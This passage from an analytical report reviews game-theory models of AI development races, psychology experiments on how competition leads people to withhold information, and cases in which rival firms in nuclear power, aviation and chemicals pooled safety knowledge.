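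In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6 and safer when it is below. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but take fewer precautions when they learn they are close. The second effect is larger only when a small lead nearly settles the race. They also found that a race becomes more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, because each side then relies partly on the other's safety work. This assumption fits AI better than one in which only the winner can cause harm, since several developers already run powerful systems.

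Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with historical cases. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would see itself as hopelessly behind and give up. Instead, the United States built missiles faster. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this boast with Sputnik, the first satellite, which everyone could observe and which showed the Americans that they were close behind and had to hurry. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret, and no race with its rivals followed.

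The cases fit the model loosely. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the missile race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had backed up its boasts. But by the paper's own figures, the Soviet Union had only four such missiles in 1961 and the United States had 40, so verifiable disclosure would have shown the Americans that they were ahead.

Two related models cover competition in which one side trails. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that if competitors are moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analysed a pact in which the trailing side gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can sometimes hold without an enforcer, because each side gains by keeping it.

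### Companies that can watch each other and respond

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses its precautions once. Real companies can watch a competitor and change course, so they can use information about what a rival is doing as well as how strong it is.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that keep advancing their technology until they stop for good. The danger of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows with the more advanced firm's technology, and no new danger arises after both stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race can't go beyond a certain ceiling, where the extra profit from advancing while a rival stands still no longer justifies the added risk. One firm can therefore stop at the ceiling, knowing that its rival will see this and stop too. Competition still takes the technology further than a monopolist would.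 In one numerical example, a monopolist would stop after about 1.9 units of time, while the ceiling for two competitors is about 3.5.

Slow detection undermines this. If firms take a long time to learn that a rival has stopped, the first to stop falls behind while the danger keeps growing. It is then an equilibrium for neither firm ever to stop, and that equilibrium is certain to end in disaster. With faster detection, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they overshoot the ceiling a little.

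Trust matters as well. If each firm thinks its rival is quite likely to be the kind that never stops, both race until disaster. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing endlessly are both equilibria, and faster detection can make things worse at first. A firm that will soon know whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for confirmation, and if both wait, neither stops. Detection has to become even faster before it is safe to stop first.

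*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh's second paper, models firms that can slow down, pause and restart. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, more slowly than a racing firm's capability, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is compared with the growth a firm gives up by pacing. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and a firm that paces advances at half of racing speed. If both firms pace, each gives up half of the net growth rate of 1, which is 0.5. A firm that paces against a racing rival gives up half of its own growth rate of 2, which is 1, while the rival's progress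 still lowers its profits. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger by an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as damaging as it really is. When the effective hazard is below 0.5, both firms prefer racing even to joint pacing. Above 1, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by pacing at least for a while, even against a racer. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on the firms' expectations.

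Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety, and firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. The formulas give each firm 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. A firm that raced against a rival that never reacted would get 0.417, so racing alone would pay best, as in the second version of the Alder and Birch example. But if the rival sees it and immediately races too, the first firm gets only 0.345. Quick, reliable observation therefore makes each firm want to match its rival's choice, where otherwise it would want to race.

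Companies can usually see only the models that competitors have released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a capability and revealing it. With the numbers above, joint pacing remains an equilibrium if the lag is at most about 0.6 units of time. If the hazard were 0.7, the lag could be at most about 0.2. They conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example through an outside evaluator. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, however, so even when better information makes mutual restraint possible, the companies still have to expect it of each other.

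### A prize for arriving first

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. In the model, three developers each choose a constant share of their computing power for capability research, give 5 per cent to safety research and use the rest to serve customers. The model covers the takeoff period, from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all three have at stake. One developer wins a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

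Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the hazard of catastrophe to be worthwhile. A rule that slowed all three companies together would be worth it for their joint profits if the delay cut the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points, the monthly discount rate. A company that delays alone affects only its own third of the danger, so it needs a cut three times as large, 0.75 points. Delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize, which raises the required cut by another 7.5 points. The total of about 8.3 points is 33 times what a common rule requires.

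| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company slows to the common-rule level and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | Differs by company | 57% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
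| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures describe a scenario, and Gan takes two of its assumptions, the 18 months and the 75 per cent, from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model can therefore show how strong the contest for the prize would have to be for companies to race that hard, but not that they would. If full-speed takeoff carried a 25 per cent risk, a common rule would lower it to 3.8 per cent, and the prize would explain an average of 44 per cent of the difference between racing and coordination, instead of 65. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed racing share.

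Open publication also removes the incentive to race in this model. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Published findings give the laggard the capability itself, whereas revealing only how capable a rival is can make the teams in Armstrong's model more reckless. Gan notes that real releases come late and incomplete, and he leaves out foreign rivals, who would read them too. He expects little from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, because it covers safety controls and audits but leaves each company free to choose its speed.

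### What restrains a race

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies hold back mainly because they fear losing their own profits, provided that each can see its rival and respond. Companies in Gan's model also fear the catastrophe, but each chooses its research share only once, so none can threaten to speed up if another does. This difference explains much of why Gan expects a voluntary pledge on speed to fail, while Fudenberg and Koh think one could hold. Their assumption is more realistic here, since a company can restart a training run within days.

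The models also differ on who creates the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it depends only on the most advanced company, so a leader that slows down removes much of it. In Gan's, all developers contribute equally, which weakens each one's reason to slow down. Gan's assumption seems closer to the truth if several companies have models able to cause a catastrophe, and Fudenberg and Koh's if one company is well ahead.

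The models differ on the effect of better safety research. In the first model, with a constant hazard, raising the speed of safety progress from half to three-quarters of racing speed halves both cutoffs, to 0.25 and 0.5. A hazard of 0.4, which had allowed only racing, now allows pacing too. In Gan's model, companies respond to better safety research partly by going faster. If that research became 25 per cent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at an unchanged pace, but only to 66 per cent because the companies speed up.

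Some theorists doubt that shared danger restrains anyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a winner-take-all race for artificial general intelligence. Because a catastrophe would hit both sides whoever caused it, a competitor expects the same harm from it whether it moves first or second, so the fear of coming second dominates its decision. This reasoning assumes that one competitor's holding back would barely change the likelihood of catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the leader can lower the risk for everyone by pausing, and its rival may then pause too.

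Whether rivals respond to a visible slowdown is therefore the most useful thing to observe. In Gan's model, companies ease off only partly when a rival nearly stops, from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies match a slowdown if they expect pacing and ignore it if they expect a race. That model has only two firms, which makes matching look easier than it would be among five or six developers, where a company that sees one competitor slow down must still guess what the others are doing.

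## Experiments on people whose interests conflict

Game theorists assume that people hide or distort what they know whenever doing so benefits them. Psychologists have tested this by giving people a reason to compete and recording what they tell each other. They have also asked opposing negotiators how they see the deal and compared their answers, much as Lim and Klein did with soldiers. Nearly everyone in these experiments was a student with little to gain or lose, so the results are better evidence of how competition changes people's behaviour than of how much it would change a company's.

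### A problem that nobody can solve alone

Much of what psychologists know about information sharing comes from the hidden profile, a task that Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. A group has to choose between several options. All members know some of the same facts, called shared information, and each also has unshared information that nobody else knows. Researchers divide the facts so that members start out favouring poor options and can identify the best one only by pooling their unshared information.

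When only some members know certain facts, groups usually talk mostly about the facts everyone already has and miss the best option. Researchers long blamed this on failures of attention or reasoning because they assumed that members were trying to help each other. Toma and Butera (2009), in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, pointed out that members often also want to do well for themselves, and tested whether competition makes the problem worse.

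Groups of three had to decide who had caused a road accident. Everyone received the same 19 facts about a collision between two cars and a motorcycle on a narrow, badly lit road. Mr X had been drinking and was going home with his son. Mrs Y had held a driving licence for only a year. Mr Z was speeding on the motorcycle to see his sick father. Each member also received three clues that the others didn't have, which made Mr X, Mrs Y or Mr Z look guilty.

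All three adults were innocent. One member knew that the culprit had been driving a car, which ruled out Mr Z. Another knew that the culprit was under 30, which ruled out Mr X. The third knew that the culprit was a man, which ruled out Mrs Y and left only the son. When Toma and Butera gave all 28 facts to individual students in a trial run, 83 per cent of them chose the son. Less obviously, each member held the clue that proved a teammate wrong.

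AI companies could face this kind of problem. Suppose three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, use the same training method, and each sees its model misbehave in a test. Alder blames the test software, Birch blames a batch of training data, and Cedar blames a hacker. But Alder never used that batch of data, Birch kept its computers offline, and Cedar wrote its own test software. Together, these facts rule out all three explanations as a common cause and suggest that the training method is responsible. A company that hears nothing from the others can keep believing its own explanation and therefore keep using the method.

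### Competing to be first

In their first experiment, Toma and Butera put 90 French psychology students into 30 groups. They told half the groups to decide together on the best answer, and the other half that being first to propose a solution is often important and that each member's goal was to outperform the others by being first with the best one. All the students kept their list of facts in front of them and knew which ones were unshared, so nobody stayed silent because they had forgotten a fact. Students were not rewarded for a right answer or penalized for a wrong one. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 84 students of various subjects, in 28 groups.

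| | First experiment, cooperating | First experiment, competing | Second experiment, cooperating | Second experiment, competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshared facts, as a proportion of all facts mentioned | 65% | 38% | 62% | 34% |
| Times that members ruled out a suspect whom one of them had favoured | 4.2 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Groups in which every member gave the right answer | 93% | 33% | 85% | 22% |
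| Groups in which at least one member gave the right answer | 93% | 60% | 85% | 50% |

The last row is the fairer comparison, because cooperating groups agreed on one answer while each competitor answered alone, and the gap there is still wide. Whether groups were told to compete or cooperate accounted for 36 per cent of the variation between groups in how much unshared information they discussed in the first experiment, and 37 per cent in the second.

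Competing groups did not mention detectably fewer of the shared facts than cooperating groups in either experiment. Toma and Butera suspect that competitors discussed these facts to look helpful or to encourage others to reveal more, but did not test this.

The competition was also mild. Students concealed clues about an imaginary accident after only a few words from an experimenter. Afterwards they rated how tense the discussion had been and whether the others had seemed like opponents who were holding things back. On a scale from 1 to 9, competing groups averaged 2.0 in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, while cooperating groups averaged 1.2 in both.

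Toma and Butera then asked which part of the discussion mattered most to the result. Groups that ruled out more suspects were more likely to be right, even after the analysis allowed for how much unshared information they had mentioned. Mentioning more unshared information did not predict success once the analysis allowed for how many suspects a group had ruled out. The two measures are correlated, and about 30 groups are too few to separate them cleanly, but the finding makes sense. Hearing that the culprit was a man helps only if somebody points out that this rules out Mrs Y, and a competitor may prefer to leave a rival's mistake uncorrected.

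In the second experiment, the researchers also asked the students whether they had been suspicious of the others or worried that the others would act unfairly. Mistrust statistically accounted for the effect of competition on both sharing and ruling out suspects. But the students answered these questions after the discussion, so some may have become suspicious because the others were holding back.

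The rule for ending the discussion probably explains part of the difference. In competing groups, the discussion stopped as soon as one member wrote down an answer, after an average of 131 seconds in the first experiment. Cooperating groups took just as long to reach their first proposal but then talked for another 85 seconds, which Toma and Butera think they used for clarification. A race between companies would be similar if one of them released a system while the others were still discussing whether it was safe.

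### Revealing, concealing and lying

People who don't want to share something can withhold it, share something else instead, or lie. Steinel, Utz and Koning (2010), in *The good, the bad and the ugly thing to do*, invented an information pooling game to study all three responses. *Information sharing as strategic behaviour* (Bălău and Utz, 2016) describes the set-up. Each player had 12 pieces of information, of which six were private and six public, and half were important. Players saw only labels, such as "important, private", and not the contents, so someone who withheld an important private item could not have misjudged its value, as they could in a hidden profile. The researchers also told players how many pieces the group needed, which gave them an idea of a fair contribution.

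Different reward systems gave some players a prosocial motive, to help the group, and others a pro-self motive, to do well individually. Across three experiments, prosocial players shared more information overall and more of their important private information. Pro-self players shared mainly public and unimportant information, which made them look cooperative, and concealed or even lied about their important private information.

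This agrees with the cheap-talk model's prediction that messages carry less information when interests diverge. It also shows that the number of messages can stay fairly high while their value falls, which the model leaves out. Anyone who judged a company's openness by how much it published could make the same mistake as a player who counted contributions.

Bălău and Utz adapted the game to a mystery about the theft of the Mona Lisa, with real clues instead of labels. In their first experiment, 125 university students each earned 3.50 euros and believed that they were working with two others over a computer network. Some saw all their clues on the screen, while others had to look for them in folders. Students shared more private information when they hadn't had to search for it, especially if they had a prosocial motive. Bălău and Utz had expected this because people who work to obtain information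 tend to feel that they own it. If so, companies may be most reluctant to share the results of their most expensive tests.

They had also expected students to share less when short of time. Actual time pressure affected how much private information students shared, but merely feeling rushed did not. Few of the other experiments on competition vary the time available, which limits what they can show about a crunch period.

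*Social Motives and Strategic Misrepresentation in Social Decision Making* (Steinel and De Dreu, 2004) reports four experiments in which people gave information to a decision maker whose choice would affect them both. Participants gave less true information and more false information when the decision maker was competitive. The difference was greater among people with prosocial values than among selfish people. So a company whose leaders sincerely want to cooperate might still mislead a competitor they think is ruthless, and the competitor would conclude that nobody can be trusted.

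Reputation inside a group can have a similar effect without any reward for competing. In three studies, de Vreeze and Matschke found that members who felt negatively about their own group subtly worked against it by withholding important private information. Rivals have seldom had a good relationship in the first place.

### Asking competitors to cooperate late

During a crunch period, a government might persuade AI companies that have competed for years to work together, perhaps by offering them a share in a common project. *Cutthroat cooperation* (Johnson, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2006) studied a small-scale version of this change. Under competitive rewards, team members gain by doing better than their teammates, and under cooperative rewards they gain when the team does well. The researchers expected teams to find it harder to move from competition to cooperation than the reverse.

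Teams that switched from competitive to cooperative rewards kept behaving much as if they were still competing, a pattern Johnson and colleagues call cutthroat cooperation. These teams made decisions faster than other cooperative teams but less accurately. They also shared less information, which partly explained their lower accuracy.

This complicates the game theory in the previous section, where a change in the payoffs could be enough to make a racing company slow down. Johnson and colleagues changed the payoffs to favour sharing, but members kept to their old behaviour. For AI companies, a fine or a common prize might be necessary for cooperation and still produce little exchange of information at first, when they would need it most.

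The experimental teams had competed only briefly, and companies that have competed for a decade could have much stronger habits. But their managers can order staff to release particular documents, and a formal instruction may overcome a habit more quickly than a new reward does. The experiment doesn't indicate which of these differences matters more.

A follow-up with the same main title, *Cutthroat cooperation* (Beersma, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2009), tested whether teams could adapt to cooperative rewards if members discussed their roles. The results supported the prediction that such discussion can neutralise the effect. One plausible reason is that members who have agreed on who does what no longer need to learn from experience how to treat each other. Two rival companies could likewise agree on who will check a reported flaw and who will tell the government.

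*Meeting the challenge of workplace change* is closer to the subject of team cognition because it examined shared mental models directly. In the experiment, 62 teams of three Chinese university students played a card game under cooperative or competitive rewards and had to adapt when conditions changed. Cooperative rewards helped members update their shared model, while competitive rewards hindered updating and performance suffered. Once the environment became uncertain, having a shared model no longer predicted team performance well.

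The difficulty here was in revising a shared mental model. Rival AI developers may well keep a shared model they formed in calmer times, such as a joint list of dangerous capabilities, but fail to update it together when a new system behaves in a way the list doesn't cover. Each would revise its own model using facts it kept to itself.

### Opponents who see the same deal

Negotiators are a useful comparison because they have opposed interests by design but still need each other to gain anything. Most experimenters use deals in which the two sides have different priorities. *Effects of Experience and Advice on Process and Performance in Negotiations* (Steinel, Abele and De Dreu, 2007) uses an exercise in which a union and management have to settle four issues, including salaries and medical coverage. Management can earn 4,000 points by keeping medical coverage low but at most 1,600 by keeping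 salaries low. The union's priorities are the reverse.

If the two sides split every issue evenly, each gets 2,000 points from its favourite issue and 800 from the other, for a total of 2,800. If management gives way completely on salaries and the union does the same on medical coverage, each gets 4,000. Many people miss such trades because they assume that whatever one side gains the other must lose, a belief researchers call the fixed-pie perception.

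Van Boven and Thompson (2003), in *A Look into the Mind of the Negotiator*, compared the mental models of people who found the best trade with those of people who didn't. Students negotiated as brokers, one of whom could profit more from rice and the other from wheat. Afterwards, like the soldiers, they rated pairs of terms from a list of 15 that included "rice", "wheat", "compromise" and "exchange information". The researchers then drew a network from each student's ratings.

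The two members of a pair had more similar networks if they had reached an optimal settlement. Their networks also reflected a better understanding of what each side stood to gain and of how to trade and exchange information. So opposed interests did not prevent people from developing similar mental models.

It is less clear that the similarity helped. The students rated the terms after the task, so their models may have become similar because they had found a good trade together. Similarity could also be a by-product of accuracy, since there are fewer ways to understand a deal than to misunderstand it. Two brokers who both believe in the fixed pie may also have similar models, and would both miss the trade.

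Van Boven and Thompson also compared ways of teaching people to see the trade. One group read the instructions and a written analysis of how both brokers could gain the most. Another negotiated for five minutes, then read the same analysis and discussed it with their opponents. According to Steinel and colleagues, the students who only read the analysis showed the least insight into the trade of any group, and their networks resembled those of pairs who had negotiated and failed. Those who had negotiated before reading it showed the most insight, and their networks resembled those of successful pairs.

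People who had spent ten weeks learning to negotiate through practice also had networks like those of novices who reached optimal settlements, but their networks were more abstract. An abstract model might transfer better from one dispute to the next, which would help parties that can't know in advance what their emergency will be about.

Steinel and colleagues tested whether the same combination improves actual deals. They assigned 68 pairs of German students to three groups. The first received three short tips, such as asking the other side what matters most to it. The second negotiated twice without tips, and the third negotiated, read the tips and negotiated again. Only the third group improved. Its pairs earned more between them, finished sooner, tried harder to solve the problem and used fewer pressure tactics. The five best individual performers won cash prizes worth about 25 to 50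 dollars, so the students had a small personal incentive to outperform other participants, though not their partner in particular.

In an earlier experiment that Steinel and colleagues describe, researchers gave students the other side's complete payoff schedule. This weakened the students' belief in a fixed pie, but few abandoned it. The result bears on models of verifiable disclosure, which assume that an audience draws the right conclusion from what it can check. If a developer published accurate evidence that both sides would gain from a pause, its rivals might still read it as an attempt to slow them down.

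Negotiators also misjudge what they have conveyed. In Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003), people trying to hide their preferences thought they had given away more than they had, and experienced negotiators trying to reveal some preferences overestimated how well their partners could discern them. Rivals can therefore easily overestimate their cross-understanding. A company may assume that everyone knows which test result would make it stop, even though it has never said so plainly.

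### American and Chinese negotiators

Those experiments measured mental models at the end of a negotiation. In a study of American and Chinese negotiators, researchers measured mental models before and after, which better shows whether opponents come to think more alike. They recruited 294 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers with some training in negotiation and paired each with someone from their own country or the other. In each pair, one person sold the other the rights to a children's television cartoon.

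Participants rated how 11 concepts related to each other, one pair at a time. Five concepts came from the case, such as the price per episode and the terms of payment. The other six were general, including competition, the relationship with the other party and the other party's emotions. The ratings ran from −4, where more of one thing means less of the other, to +4, where the two rise together. The researchers measured the similarity between two negotiators by correlating their ratings.

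Average similarity rose from 0.20 before the negotiation to 0.33 afterwards. The researchers also report starting averages of 0.15 for pairs from different countries and 0.32 for pairs from the same country. Only about a fifth of the pairs were mixed, so the overall starting average should have been about 0.29 rather than 0.20, and the convergence may have been much smaller than it seems. The researchers also list 157 pairs, but 294 people make only 147.

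Even 0.33 is a weak resemblance, yet every pair in this study reached an agreement. People evidently need to see only part of a deal the same way to sign it.

People with a stronger need for closure, the desire for quick and definite answers, changed their mental models less during the negotiation (correlation −0.39). Pairs with a high need for closure ended with less similar models and lower joint profits. People with more concern for face, meaning their reputation and how others see them, changed their models more (correlation 0.22), and their pairs did better. Both relationships were stronger in the mixed pairs.

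A second study had 55 pairs negotiate a contract for robots that make car batteries. The correlations were similar, at −0.42 for need for closure and 0.29 for concern for face. Twenty pairs failed to agree. The Chinese participants were told to be indirect and think of the group, and the Americans to be direct and individualistic, so some of the cultural difference came from the instructions.

The researchers warn that they can't draw a causal conclusion, since people who expect to reach an agreement may start to see things the other side's way. The stakes were again low. In the first study, participants received course credit or $25, and the contract had no consequences for them afterward.

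The findings on need for closure are more worrying for a crunch period, because time pressure increases it. People who have to settle something by tomorrow are more inclined to fix on their first interpretation, and the cartoon and robot studies suggest that this is most harmful when the two sides come from different countries. Applying those studies to time pressure is an extrapolation, since the researchers measured need for closure with a questionnaire and didn't hurry anyone. Still, it suggests that Chinese and American officials would find it easier to align their mental models before an emergency than during one.

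The result for concern for face is harder to reconcile with earlier findings. Fear of looking incompetent seemed to make it harder for the business students in Janardhanan and colleagues' study to understand their teammates. Here, people who cared more about their image were more willing to adopt the other side's view. The difference may arise because the two questionnaires measure different things. A negotiator who wants to seem gracious may listen more carefully, while a student who wants to seem clever may just talk. For companies, the effect would depend largely on whether their representatives wanted to impress the other side or their own shareholders.

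### A common picture of the facts

The cultural study compared people who differed in temperament, but such people also differ in many other ways. A stronger method is to change something that might make mental models converge and observe the effect. Swaab, Postmes and colleagues (2002) did this in *Multiparty Negotiation Support* with groups negotiating a dispute over how to use an area of land. Some groups had a system that displayed the relevant information visually, and control groups did not.

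Negotiators' perceptions of the situation converged more when they had the display. Their groups also felt more cohesive and more like a single unit, reached consensus more easily, and were happier with the process. Since the researchers decided who got the display, it's reasonable to attribute these effects to it. It's unclear whether people agreed because they saw the facts alike or because they had come to feel like a group. Swaab and colleagues conclude that unambiguous information helps negotiators develop shared mental models.

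A land dispute suits this treatment unusually well. The parties can look at the same map without giving anything up, because none of them owns the facts on it. Each can also use the shared outline for its own plans, as the collectors and biologists did with the outline of California. The equivalent for AI developers would be a display of public facts, such as known incidents or the results of outside tests on released models. Information about the capabilities of a model still in training belongs to one company, so a display can include it only if that company agrees.

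### What conflict leaves out of a shared model

Much of the apparent conflict between the experiments on sharing and those on negotiation comes from what the participants' mental models contained. Students who want to win conceal clues from each other, while brokers and union leaders come to see a deal in similar ways. But the competitors in Toma and Butera's groups discussed common knowledge as freely as anyone. They withheld facts that only they knew and remarks that would have corrected a rival.

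The negotiators came to a similar understanding of which issues mattered and how they were connected. The researchers didn't ask whether the two sides had the same beliefs about private matters, such as the lowest price a seller would accept. Two people can agree that price is linked to the terms of payment while each keeps their own price limit secret.

Conflicting interests therefore seem to make shared models smaller more than they prevent them. The models still include common facts and the outline of an exchange, but tend to omit private facts and corrections. This could make agreement between AI companies rather deceptive. Alder and Birch might use the same list of warning signs and have the same idea of what a pause involves, so a questionnaire would find similar models. Yet Alder might have a private test result showing that one of the signs had already appeared.

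The experiments also differ in the kind of conflict. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Acar-Burkay, Schei and Warlop (2020) gave some negotiators an individualistic motive, to maximise their own profit, and others a cooperative one, to do well for both sides. They recorded 108 negotiations between business students, who each earned 15 euros for a session. Mixed pairs made the highest profits, mainly because they did more to solve the problem, whereas two cooperators are apt to settle for an easy compromise. Mixed and cooperative pairs also formed better relationships, which had lasted when the researchers contacted the students seven months later.

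So self-interest alone need not stop people from understanding each other. But an individualist doesn't mind if the other side also does well, whereas Toma and Butera told the participants who were competing to outperform the rest of their group. Anyone who cares about being ahead loses something whenever a rival learns. Acar-Burkay and colleagues also cite 1970 work by Harold Kelley and Anthony Stahelski, in which cooperative people switched to competing when they met selfish ones, while the selfish ones seldom changed. Other researchers have found that selfish people adapt to cooperative ones instead, and the question is still open.

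It is hard to say whether higher stakes would lead competitors to share more or less. The students withheld clues when they had nothing to lose by sharing them, and a company that shares a test result may lose customers or its lead, which is a reason to expect companies to conceal more. But none of these experiments gave competitors a common danger. No student would have been harmed if the group blamed Mrs Y, while a company that conceals a flaw in a widely used technique may suffer from the resulting disaster along with everyone else. An experiment in which every competitor lost more from a wrong answer than it could gain by winning would resemble the race between AI developers more closely than any of these.

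In a crunch period, a government and a developer are more like the negotiators than the students who raced to name the culprit. The government wants warning of dangers and the developer wants permission to operate, so each has something the other values, and neither needs the other to fail. The same is often true of a developer and an outside researcher who wants access to its model. Two developers with a similar chance of reaching transformative AI first are more like the students. They would probably learn to describe the dangers in the same words, but each would have a motive to withhold evidence that the other was wrong about those dangers.

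## Competing companies that shared safety knowledge in other industries

Unlike the students in those experiments, who had almost nothing at stake, companies in several industries had a great deal at stake when they pooled knowledge they could have kept to themselves. Five cases are documented well enough to examine: nuclear utilities, airlines, chemical companies, chip makers and internet platforms. They differ in what the firms shared, who ran the exchange, what a firm risked by holding back and what improved afterwards. Most of the published results compare an industry before and after the sharing began, and they often come from the organisation that claims credit for the improvement.

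### Nuclear utilities

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran America's other reactors feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them, and they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. The Nuclear Energy Institute (1999), the industry's trade association, quoted INPO's first chairman, the utility executive William Lee, on what they had learned: "we're all held hostage by the performance of the weakest among us".

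The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) writes standards for running a nuclear plant and sends teams to check whether each plant meets them. The teams include staff on loan from other utilities, so an operator from one company examines another's control room and can bring back better practices. Inspectors visit roughly every two years and grade the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the chief executives at a closed annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant sits among peers who know its grade. INPO also circulates reports of equipment failures and near-accidents.

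A poor grade also costs money. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants. It requires them to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency, can go further and close a plant. According to King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), INPO had twice given the Commission its assessment of a utility, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. Because INPO so rarely reported anyone, operators could speak fairly frankly to its inspectors, but they knew it could report them.

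American reactors became much more reliable. In 1980 they produced about 56 per cent of the electricity they would have generated at constant full power, and in 2000 about 88 per cent. A plant that seldom breaks down has fewer emergencies, but this figure measures safety only indirectly. In 2009 an industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee that no American commercial reactor had injured a member of the public with radiation in over 50 years. That period includes two decades before INPO existed, so the record can't show what INPO added.

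In his 1994 book about the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), Joseph Rees concluded that it had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. He is probably right, but it is hard to separate INPO's contribution from that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits the improvement since about 2000 to the utilities' own safety culture, the Commission, INPO and a change in the Commission's rules, but does not estimate how much each contributed. Every US company with a power reactor belongs to INPO, so members cannot be compared with non-members.

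Nobody has measured the mental models of nuclear operators across companies as Lim and Klein measured those of soldiers, but INPO gave operators many of the things that produce shared models in a team. They learned the same standards, studied the same failures and worked in each other's plants. Of the five arrangements, INPO probably came closest to producing a single model of how to do the work.

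### Airlines

In 1996 two American airliners crashed within ten weeks of each other, killing 340 people. In February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent in ten years (Matthews 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). Airlines, aircraft manufacturers, pilots' unions and government agencies then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to find ways to meet that goal. Its members decide by consensus and make voluntary commitments. In the team's first decade, they studied past crashes in detail, agreed on the causes and chose the remedies that seemed likely to save the most lives.

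In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry set up the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) system to pool flight data. By 2016 its members included 45 airlines, and the operators that voluntarily gave it data accounted for 99 per cent of American airline operations, according to NHTSA (2016), the federal road safety agency, which was looking for lessons for cars. MITRE's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years Advancing Aviation Safety* calls MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, the "analytic arm" of the system. Because an intermediary does the analysis, an airline can learn about a hazard without seeing a competitor's records.

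Airlines adopt CAST recommendations voluntarily, but FAA inspectors check whether carriers have considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS identify. Inspectors can put carriers that haven't under closer surveillance, according to FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*.

The FAA says the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. ASIAS's *About* gives the same percentage for a different measure, the rate of fatal accidents, and dates the announcement to 2007. The improvement lasted. *Increase Aviation Safety* (2021) reports that American carriers had between 0.1 and 0.76 deaths per 100 million people on board in each year from 2016 to 2020, less than a seventh of the government's target ceiling.

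SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* credits CAST's measures with the whole 83 per cent fall, which overstates their effect. Airlines were replacing old aircraft over the same years, and the FAA ordered them to fit better ground-collision warning systems. The industry also set its goal just after an exceptionally bad year, so some improvement was likely anyway if the baseline included that year. But luck is unlikely to explain such a large fall, or why deaths stayed so low afterwards.

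The pooled flight data can explain little of that first decade's success, because ASIAS began only at the end of it. Such data also have to reach someone who will act on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found thousands of close encounters between planes and helicopters in existing records for that airport.

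The members of CAST came to share a dataset and a list of hazards with agreed remedies. To reach consensus, manufacturers, pilots and airlines had to agree on why particular planes had crashed, so they must also have shared much of their understanding of the causes. This did not involve their views of each other's fares, routes and finances.

### Chemical companies

The chemical industry's effort had a similar motive to the utilities' but a very different result. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and few people distinguished one company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, introduced Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member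 had to adopt. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy, uncontrolled or inherently unsafe.

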